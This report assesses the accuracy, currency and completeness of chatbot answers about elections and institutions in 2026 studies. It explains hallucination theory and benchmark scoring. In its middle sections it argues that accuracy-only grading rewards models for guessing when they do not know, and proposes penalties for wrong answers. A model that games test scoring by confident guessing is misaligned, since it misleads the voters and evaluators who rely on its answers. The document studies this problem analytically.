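# How well people and language models verify factual claims about institutions and the media

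## Claims about institutions and what it takes to verify them

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and people now ask them about governments, courts, companies, elections and news outlets much as they would ask a search engine. Many of the answers are right, but some are false or out of date, and the wording does little to help readers tell which, because it is equally fluent either way. Verifying a claim means finding evidence, independent of whoever made the claim, that settles whether it is true.

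The date of an election is a simple claim to verify. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 2,400 prompts about voting in ten US states to models from six developers for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research non-profit. In two responses, Meta's model, Muse Spark, gave the date of Election Day as November 4, 2026. A long-standing section of the U.S. Code, *Time of election* (2023), sets congressional elections for the "Tuesday next after the 1st Monday in November" of every even-numbered year. In 2026 the first Monday of November fell on the 2nd, so the election fell on the 3rd.

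This date is easier to verify than most claims about institutions because it can be checked against a law and a calendar, neither of which depends on Meta or ISD. A second chatbot that gave November 3 would add little evidence, since it may have drawn on the same web pages as the first. Congress could have changed the section since the 2023 edition of the Code, but that is unlikely because the credits under the text list no act later than 1934.

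### Kinds of claim, by what settles them

An institutional claim is a true or false statement about what a public body, company, court, university or news outlet is, did, said or requires. "The court ruled against the state" is an institutional claim, but "The court is too political" is not, because no document could settle it. Sorting institutional claims by the evidence that would settle them helps a checker know where to look.

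The evidence for who holds an office, or who is running for one, is an official record, such as a certified result, a notice of appointment or a list of candidate filings. These records can change from week to week. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the US democracy group States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers while Arizona's 2026 race for governor had at least nine declared candidates and filings were still coming in.

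A rule's requirements depend on the text in force on the relevant date, which may be in more than one place. Arizona gives voters a few days after an election to "cure" a mail ballot by confirming a signature that officials could not match. An older provision allowed five business days when a federal office was on the ballot. A later act, HB 2785, replaced that with five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 election cycles. For an election on November 3, 2026, the deadline would be November 10 under the old rule but is November 8 under the new one. Someone who found only the older provision would be relying on a real statute but would get a deadline two days too late.

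Claims about what an institution did or decided can be checked against its own records, such as judgments, roll-call votes, minutes or orders. Claims about rules often depend on these decisions. For example, whether Pennsylvania may reject a mail ballot because the voter left the date off the envelope depends on a 2025 court ruling that a date defect alone cannot disqualify an otherwise valid ballot. Each of the six models in the ISD study missed that ruling in English, Spanish or both.

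A recording or transcript shows only what an institution said. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that the company's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach 2.5 billion users, according to Anchor Change's newsletter post *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. Video of the event would prove that he said this, but the number rests on Google's internal counts. Partway through a study by States United, Google's AI search began returning only lists of links for election questions, and the researchers asked the product why. The reply mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise, and the study's key findings list commercial pressure as one cause of the change. But a language model wrote that reply, so it is poor evidence of why Google acted.

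Claims about ownership and funding can be checked against company registers, annual accounts and tax filings. An organisation's page about itself is a starting point, and is more useful when it includes details that readers can check elsewhere. ISD, for example, prints its US tax number beside its claim to non-profit status, so anyone can look up the number in government records.

Reading or watching a news item shows what the outlet reported, but checking whether the report was right takes separate evidence. For example, a picture caption in an NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), states that about 42 percent of chatbot users use them to search for information, and credits the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew's report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 42 percent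 of all US adults use chatbots to search for information. Since 49 percent of adults use chatbots, the share among users is about 86 percent, roughly twice the figure in the caption.

### Five properties of an answer

An answer can meet some of five standards and still be useless because it fails another. It is true if it matches the facts, and current if it matches the facts on the day the reader needs it. It is complete if it includes what the reader must know to act on it safely. It is supported if the page it cites backs it, and traceable if the reader can follow the answer to evidence that settles the question.

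An outdated answer to a question about the present is, strictly speaking, false. It deserves its own name because newer evidence would correct it, whereas no record ever supported an invented deadline. For example, Muse Spark gave August 4 as the date of Arizona's primary, which was correct until early 2026, when the state moved the primary to July 21.

An answer about voting rules can be true but incomplete. Utah, for example, requires mail voters to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but officials count a ballot without them if they can verify the signature. A voter who forgot the digits and read only about the requirement might think their vote won't count. When ISD asked the models about the digits directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature fallback. Of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained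 the fallback.

ISD's coding scheme separates these properties. Its analysts marked each response to an ordinary voter question as accurate and clear, incomplete or hedging, outdated, or verifiably inaccurate, and they recorded citations separately. Completeness depends most on judgment, because someone has to decide what a full answer contains. ISD's reference answers included deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes in the law, so a short, correct reply could omit much of what they contained.

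Results can look very different under a narrower test. States United found no factual errors in the 402 responses it collected in early 2026, but 88.9 percent of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor omitted at least one candidate, though everyone listed was a real candidate. ChatGPT also mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4 percent of its responses. That figure is a narrower measure than traceability, because the responses had about ten links each and some of those would have led to good evidence. For candidates, though, many of the links were to Wikipedia and almost none were to the official site. Google's bare lists of links contain no claims that could be true or false, and they leave the reader to do all the tracing.

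Whether a source supports a claim is also separate from whether the claim is true. If a chatbot repeated the NPR caption's claim about the habits of chatbot users and cited the caption, its answer would be supported but false. A correct date for Election Day would be unsupported if the linked page never mentioned the date.

Figures that combine the properties are hard to use. According to the headline of the Anchor Change post, AI tools are wrong 90 percent of the time on election questions. Forum AI, the company that produced the figure, counted a response as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. A response could therefore be counted in the 90 percent even if every sentence in it was true.

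### How a chatbot produces an answer

When a chatbot writes without looking anything up, what it writes comes from training. Developers feed the model text and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well, then train it further to answer questions. The training text stops at a cutoff date. The model keeps the adjusted numbers but not the documents, so it has no stored page on Arizona's primary to consult and usually no record of where a date came from. It produces an answer one small piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it.

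A language model's training text may contain a mistake, or very little information about a county office or a minor agency. A legislature may change a rule after the training cutoff. Where the text has little information, the statistics of training can lead the model to produce a plausible date or document name that appeared nowhere in it.

Many chatbots can also search the web before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The system turns the user's question into a search query, and a search engine returns pages. The system then gives the model passages from those pages along with the question, and the model writes an answer with links. This is useful largely because the pages can be newer than the model's cutoff.

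Language models sometimes answer without searching the web. ISD turned on web search for its tests, but some responses still had no citations, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of these uncited responses to ordinary voter questions were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. When a model does search, its query may omit the state or year, or be too broad to find the relevant exception.

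Searches can also return outdated or unreliable pages. Old PDFs and pages from past elections stay live on official sites. Several large news organisations block AI companies' web crawlers, so, as Anchor Change points out, more of the search results come from sites that remain open, including pages written for chatbots to find. Topics with few reliable pages, known as data voids, are the easiest to fill with such material. Lists of candidates change faster than periodic retrieval picks them up.

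The model can still write a bad answer from good pages. It may repeat an old date from training, blend two states' rules or drop a condition. In some of ISD's Spanish responses, literal translation confused voting locations with county election offices. The answer may also link to a page that does not support the sentence it is attached to.

Only a model's finished answer is visible from outside, but comparing models can hint at where an answer went wrong. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave Arizona's old cure deadline at least once, and the models' accuracy rates across all the Arizona questions were within 23 percentage points of each other. de la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current pages were hard to find. For Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30 to 83 percent. Every model had access to the same web, so differences between the models are the likelier cause there. This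 inference is tentative because ISD ran each prompt once, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try.

Some questions cannot be answered from any single page. A voter's polling place depends on an address and a precinct map, so the sensible reply is a link to the state's lookup tool. In the States United study, ChatGPT named a state election site in 88.2 percent of its responses about polling places, compared with 33.6 percent of its responses to other questions.

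Developers have also begun to rely on organisations that maintain election data. OpenAI announced that from autumn 2026 ChatGPT would take registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a non-profit, and election-night counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic, through a partnership with Democracy Works, directs Claude's users to a service called TurboVote. These arrangements mostly cover procedure. The Anchor Change post, written by a member of the Democracy Works board, acknowledges that information about candidates is harder.

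### How many people ask

The share of people who rely on such answers depends heavily on the wording of the question. In Pew's survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 24 percent use chatbots daily and, as noted above, that 42 percent use them to search for information. Florida Politics reported that a 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, put the share who use AI to find information at 60 percent. The AP-NORC figure is higher because "AI" covers more than "chatbots" does, since use of AI can hardly have fallen between the two polls.

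Search summaries reach more people than chatbots do. In the February survey, 60 percent of adults said they read them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), also for Pew, found that by August 77 percent said they came across them at least sometimes. The two figures measure different things, since people can come across a summary without reading it. Both depend on people recognising a summary, and about one adult in ten was not sure in each survey.

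In the February survey, 13 percent said they got news from chatbots. In August, Pew instead asked how often people get news this way. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15 percent do so at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025. Another 20 percent rarely do, bringing the total to 35 percent. The Reuters Institute asks about weekly use. Its 2026 survey of 48 markets shows a rise from 7 to 10 percent, according to the University of Oxford, but no rise in the UK or the US, as Press Gazette noted. The US result can be consistent with Pew's because most of the growth Pew found was among people who get news from chatbots sometimes or rarely. The share of Americans who "often" do rose only from 2 to 3 percent.

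Poll results on AI and voting vary widely. Pew asked about it in October, in the survey behind Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). AP-NORC had asked two weeks earlier, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results. The pollster Change Research surveyed registered voters for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). The Anchor Change post reports a poll conducted with the Rainey Center, and the survey firm Verasight published its own *Views on AI in elections*.

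| Source | Asked in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | October | Are using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Anchor Change | May | Have ever used AI to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% |
| Labow | September | Have used or plan to use AI to find out how to vote | 12% |
| Caucus AI | May | Are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
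| Labow | September | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Verasight | March | Use chatbots to fact-check something they saw or heard | 24% |

Pew's 8 percent and AP-NORC's 21 percent both describe US adults, and AP-NORC's margin of error of 2.9 points is too small to explain the gap. The difference in wording probably explains it, because AP-NORC counted people who planned to use AI as well as those who already had, and asked about AI in general. Pew's figure is the better estimate of how many people had received chatbot answers about the election by mid-October. The Change Research figure needs more caution, because the firm recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages.

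*Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the Rainey Center's 9 percent as people who "planned to use" language models for research on the midterms. But the poll had asked voters whether they had ever used AI to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter.

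## Why language models invent plausible facts

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three hallucinated. PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television trade body. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

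OpenAI's definition of hallucination covers only statements that are both plausible and false, so it excludes gibberish, which current models rarely write, and lucky guesses. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A correct guess is not a hallucination under this definition, even though the same guesswork usually gives a wrong date. Some researchers instead define hallucination as text with no basis in the training data or the prompt, which would include the lucky guess.

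Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Its answers, 2 or 3, were intrinsic hallucinations because the word was in the question. A false statement about a document in the prompt is also intrinsic. The PGGB answers are extrinsic, like most invented claims about institutions.

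OpenAI's definition covers outdated answers, such as Arizona's old primary date, and copied mistakes, such as a repeat of NPR's caption about chatbot users. Unlike a copied mistake, an invented fact has no source that someone could correct. Lying is different because a liar believes the statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. A wrong answer alone is not evidence of that belief or intent, and a model can invent facts without either.

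Asking the same question several times can help distinguish invented facts from copied mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong. A model that had picked up one wrong date from a web page would probably have repeated it, so the varying answers suggest it was guessing. Consistent answers are harder to interpret, since a model can also make the same bad guess every time.

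### Recognising valid statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why models invent facts, first in the 2025 preprint and then in a revised version in *Nature* in 2026. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. Their argument begins with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions.

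The argument assumes ideal conditions for this base model. The training text contains no errors for the model to copy, and it may include many statements like "I don't know", which count as valid. Every plausible statement is either valid or an error. Real training text is messier, so real error rates should be higher than the minimum the argument yields.

Suppose someone mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal number of errors picked at random, and the task is to sort them into two piles. A language model can do this without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Statements above a cut-off go in the valid pile and the rest go in the error pile. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and proved that:

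error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. If the model sorts 10 percent of the statements wrongly, the share of what it writes that is wrong will be at least about 20 percent minus the two corrections.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the sorting test. Half of the test consists of errors, so each of the |E| errors accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. If a false statement is sorted as valid, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

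Valid statements that fall below the cut-off, and so are classed as errors, also lead the model to write false statements, but less directly. Together they may make up a large share of the training text. A well-trained model gives statements below the cut-off about the same total probability as the training text does. But each of these statements has a tiny probability and few are valid, so most of that total has to fall on errors.

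The corrections are often small. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. The other correction, δ, is the gap between the shares of the training text and of the model's output that lie above the cut-off. Ordinary training tends to close this gap. If the gap is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the cut-off would improve the model's predictions, and training should make an adjustment that simple.

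A base model makes fewer errors of a given kind when that kind is easier to recognise. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely makes spelling mistakes. It is more likely to get birthdays wrong, because no pattern separates true ones from false ones.

### Facts that appear only once

Many facts about institutions, like people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them from other facts. For example, you can't infer who runs a county's elections from its name and size. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for such facts, a base model's error rate is at least about as high as the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

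An example with an invented country shows where this number comes from. The country's prime minister appears in the training text 40,000 times. Each of its 500 counties has an election clerk, and 1,000 statements in the text name one of these clerks. Of those statements, 800 are about the clerks of 50 large counties, with 16 for each clerk. The clerks of another 200 counties are named once each, and those of the remaining 250 are never named.

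The once-seen share for clerks is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. It estimates how much is missing from the text, using a method Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the statements so far concern counties that came up only once, about a fifth of any further statements would probably concern counties that have not come up at all. The model may still get the 200 once-seen clerks right, since it may have memorised them. But if people ask about counties in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about a fifth of their questions will be about clerks who are absent from the text. A base model will answer most of these with a likely-sounding name, because a name usually follows the words "the county clerk is".

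The share of questions about missing clerks could easily be higher, since people in small counties vote too. If people in all 500 counties asked equally often, half the questions would be about missing clerks, and the error rate could approach 50 percent. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may be higher than their bound when users' questions differ from the training text. The prime minister's name, by contrast, is easy to learn. After a change of government the model might give the previous prime minister's name, but that answer would be outdated rather than invented.

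The full version of the bound has correction terms as well. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the error rate is no lower than

once-seen share − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For the 1,000 statements about clerks, the term with N in it comes to more than 2, or 200 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a collection that small. The example illustrates only the reasoning. With 100 million statements about birthdays, the corrections other than δ come to about 2 percentage points, so a once-seen share of 20 percent would guarantee an error rate of about 18 percent in a well-calibrated model.

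Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen only once, so the bound cannot be much higher. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data does not explain every invention. Models have often fabricated references, even though academic papers usually appear in several places, such as journals, CVs and reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The model's design can also cause errors in counting letters. Most models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled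 the word out and counted correctly.

### Why later training leaves some guesses in place

Developers train base models further before release, partly to reduce hallucinations, and several methods do reduce them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this progress. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, if a model doesn't know a county clerk's name and picks one from 1,000 equally plausible names, it earns 0.001 points on average.

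The same team checked ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that accuracy alone can be misleading. When the team ran two OpenAI models on it, o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 percent, so o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8 percent wrongly and abstained on 2.6 percent, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8 percent wrongly and abstained on 63.2 percent. OpenAI had earlier published somewhat different figures with the same pattern. When the instructions made clear that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy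 in the first test was not due to knowing less.

This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, and weaker evidence that these rewards are a main reason hallucinations persist. Developers do use test scores to choose between methods and versions, but nobody in this work trained two otherwise identical models under different grading and compared them. GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released a model that abstains often while most tests still punished abstention.

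### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues' proposed fix is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, a tester can therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t).

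For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. At 75 percent the average is exactly 0, and at 60 percent it is −0.6. The guess at the county clerk, worth 0.001 points under ordinary grading, now costs almost 3 points. A threshold of 50 percent needs a penalty of 1, and one of 90 percent needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2, but this is a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.)

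Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the US SAT once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that the tester should state the penalty in the question, and that developers should build it into the tests they already use instead of into separate hallucination tests. How much a wrong answer matters depends on the use. For example, a wrong capacity limit for an elevator is more harmful than a wrong expansion of an acronym. If the penalty isn't stated, the best balance between answering and abstaining is subjective, and only a perfect model can be best at every penalty. If it is stated, the same model can guess more when the penalty is low and abstain more when it is high.

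### An experiment with stated penalties

In February 2026 the team tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they agreed, the first answer was kept. Otherwise, the reply became "I don't know". The instructions expressed each penalty as an equivalent amount of credit for abstaining. The table gives average scores per question, without the check and then with it.

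| Model | No grading rule stated, accuracy only | Stated: errors cost nothing | Stated: errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy grading, the check reduced errors but lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared only about that score would not use it. When the grading rule was stated, the check raised every score. Kalai and colleagues take this as support for stating penalties.

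The result for unpenalised errors is weaker than it looks, because the check worked differently there. Abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers, and the gains were only 0.01 or 0.02. The check also improves scores under penalties that the question does not mention. When the team applied a penalty of 1 to the ordinary answers, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped the models without the check, raising Grok 4's score, for example, from 0.02 to 0.22. The experiment covered models that had already been trained, so it shows which methods would score better on such a test, but not how a model trained under one would behave.

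### When a model answers and when it abstains

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of whether its answer is likely to be right. Earlier research, which Kalai and colleagues review in the preprint, found such signals both by asking models how sure they were and by examining their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a prompt. The base version of GPT-4 also gave probabilities on multiple-choice questions that closely matched its success rate. The match was weaker after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred outputs. Later training can therefore weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

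The 2026 experiment tested whether stated penalties would affect when models answered and when they abstained. In all but one case, the models abstained more often as the required confidence rose, so the penalties did affect them. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The team measured only the models' replies, so the experiment cannot explain which internal steps lead a model to answer or abstain.

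Checking whether two attempts agree is a rough external substitute for an internal signal. It works for questions like Kalai's birthday, where the model's guesses vary, but would miss an error that the model makes every time. It also requires generating and comparing two answers for each reply.

### What abstention and search change

The bound applies to base models whose probabilities match their training text, so it does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a program that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be a badly calibrated model of text, since people do not write that way, but a useful chatbot does not need to imitate how often people say "I don't know".

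A model does not need to be large to abstain well. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply abstain from a question in that language, while a model with some Māori has to determine whether it has enough to answer. In that sense, partial knowledge can make hallucination more likely.

Web search changes which facts a language model is likely to get wrong. A county clerk's name that appeared once or never in the training text may be easy to find, because a single page on the county's website is enough. The hard facts are then those with no findable page and those whose old pages outnumber the new ones. The share of facts that appeared only once in the training text is a poor predictor of these errors. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" still reward guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

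Late-2025 results from a Google benchmark suggest that web search can make language models more accurate. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores for questions answered from memory and for tasks with web search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent from memory and 83.8 percent with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7 percent, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 and 73.2 percent. The tasks were different, so the gains can't be attributed to search alone. Still, the gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from about 46 points to 11, which suggests that memorised knowledge matters much less when a model can search.

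### Results on a test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is one of the few prominent tests that deduct points for errors. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, business, health and other fields. Some concern institutions, such as which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Models answer without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a partly right answer or an abstention 0. The average, multiplied by 100, is the model's net score. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 makes an answer worthwhile if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

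In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting with a net score of 67. The two scores are not on quite the same scale, but the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is real and probably larger than the difference in scores. It does not seem to come from memorising the published questions, since 86 models did almost equally well on the public and private questions when version 1.1 launched.

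The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly right or declined to answer. The rate is meant to measure what a model does when it does not have the right answer, and it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 percent of all questions wrongly. These make up about 57 percent of the 21 percent it did not answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57 percent.

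The next table compares this with some earlier results. The wrong-answer column and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are derived from the published figures. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | Version of test | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
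| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Haiku and Fable 5.1 gave nearly the same number of wrong answers on the same version of the test, but Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was almost three times as high. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it skipped. Fable 5.1 answered four times as many questions correctly, so it had far fewer questions in that second group. Haiku abstained on most of the questions it could not answer, while Fable 5.1 abstained on only 6.6 percent of all questions. Fable 5.1 got more questions right than its predecessor, Fable 5, but also more wrong, and the two models' net scores were level.

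Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 4 percent. Whatever their accuracy, at most about 4 percent of their answers to all the questions can therefore have been wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. The trade-off is that they answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which has the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, at different settings. Carbon makes so few errors that it would be among the top three if its accuracy were much above 65 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 percent, which fits OpenAI's point that a model can abstain well without knowing much.

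These error rates do not apply to ordinary questions about institutions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert should be able to answer and used models' results to make sure they were hard. Fewer than 2 percent of the original questions have answers that first became available in 2025, so the test measures memory far more than how up to date a model is.

The ranking also depends on the penalty. If wrong answers cost 3 points instead of 1, which suits someone who wants to be 75 percent sure, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 with the same answers. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 percent would beat that with an accuracy of only about 50 percent. Fable 5.1, which got 67 percent right and 24 percent wrong on the older version, would score about −4, slightly worse than a model that never answered.

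## How accurate, current and complete chatbot answers about voting are

Voters ask easier questions than those in AA-Omniscience, and most chatbots can search the web before they answer. Even so, published failure rates for answers about recent elections range from 0 to 90 percent. This range exaggerates how much chatbots vary, because the studies asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

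In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects brought election officials and AI researchers together at Columbia University to rate five models, including ChatGPT-4 and Llama 2. Fortune (2024) reported that all five failed to some degree on basic questions. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024), the project's own report, described the answers as often inaccurate and misleading. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these results don't measure how well current ones answer.

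### Why the rates run from 0 to 90 percent

At least seven organisations, including ISD and States United, tested chatbots on elections in 2026. Demos, a British think tank, ran its test in March, before Scotland voted in May, and found errors in 34.1 percent of responses. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that chatbots confused candidates and misstated the ID rules. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news, some of them on elections, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star.

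Between February and August, the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University's law school tested how chatbots respond to false claims of election fraud (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, discussed the results with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

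Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US non-profit, has the largest collection of chatbot answers. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, its founder, Gardner (2026), announced interim results from 151,872 answers by seven products, although the figures on voting rules come from a smaller October sample. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post article, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for an address in every US county.

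| Study | Date | Questions and chatbots | Judge | Counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Jan–Feb 2026 | Basic questions on three states; ChatGPT and Google's AI search | Researchers, using official sites | Any false factual claim | 0% |
| States United | Sept–Oct 2025 | Three basic questions on six states; same two products | Researchers | Any false factual claim | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
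| ISD | June 2026 | 15 practical questions on each of ten states, in English; six models | Seven analysts, after a first pass by a language model | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| ISD | June 2026 | Same | Same | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| IFPG | Oct 2026 | Common Google searches about voting; seven products | Dewey Digital, which ran the test | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
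| Demos | March 2026 | Questions on Scotland's election | Demos | Any error in the response | 34.1% |
| Brennan Center | Feb–Aug 2026 | Election conspiracy theories; major chatbots | Brennan Center | Factual error or bad citation | 50% |
| Washington Post | Oct 2026 | Voter guides for over 3,000 addresses; six chatbots | The Post | Congressional district not given | 48% |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | Election questions; four chatbots | Forum AI's own model | Factual error | 36% |
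| Forum AI | May 2026 | Same | Same | Factual error, bias or poor source | 90% |

The same answer can pass the first of these tests and fail the last. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells an Arizona voter that she can vote by mail, but omits the deadline for requesting a ballot and links to a foreign state-controlled outlet. States United would record no factual error, ISD would probably code the answer as incomplete, and Forum AI would fail it for its source.

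The best match in the table is between ISD's 12 percent and IFPG's 13.9 percent, both of which are shares of answers to practical voting questions that were out of date or wrong. The figures are close even though the two groups used different questions, products and months. About one in eight is a reasonable estimate for such questions in closely contested states, but it averages over products that differ greatly.

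### What ISD found with four codes

ISD's 2,400 responses include 900 answers to practical questions in each language. Seven of the 15 questions, such as whether someone else may return a voter's ballot, were the same in every state. The other eight were about each state's own rules, especially rules that had changed or might soon change. Researchers wrote a full reference answer to each question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems in the responses, and the analysts gave each response one of four codes.

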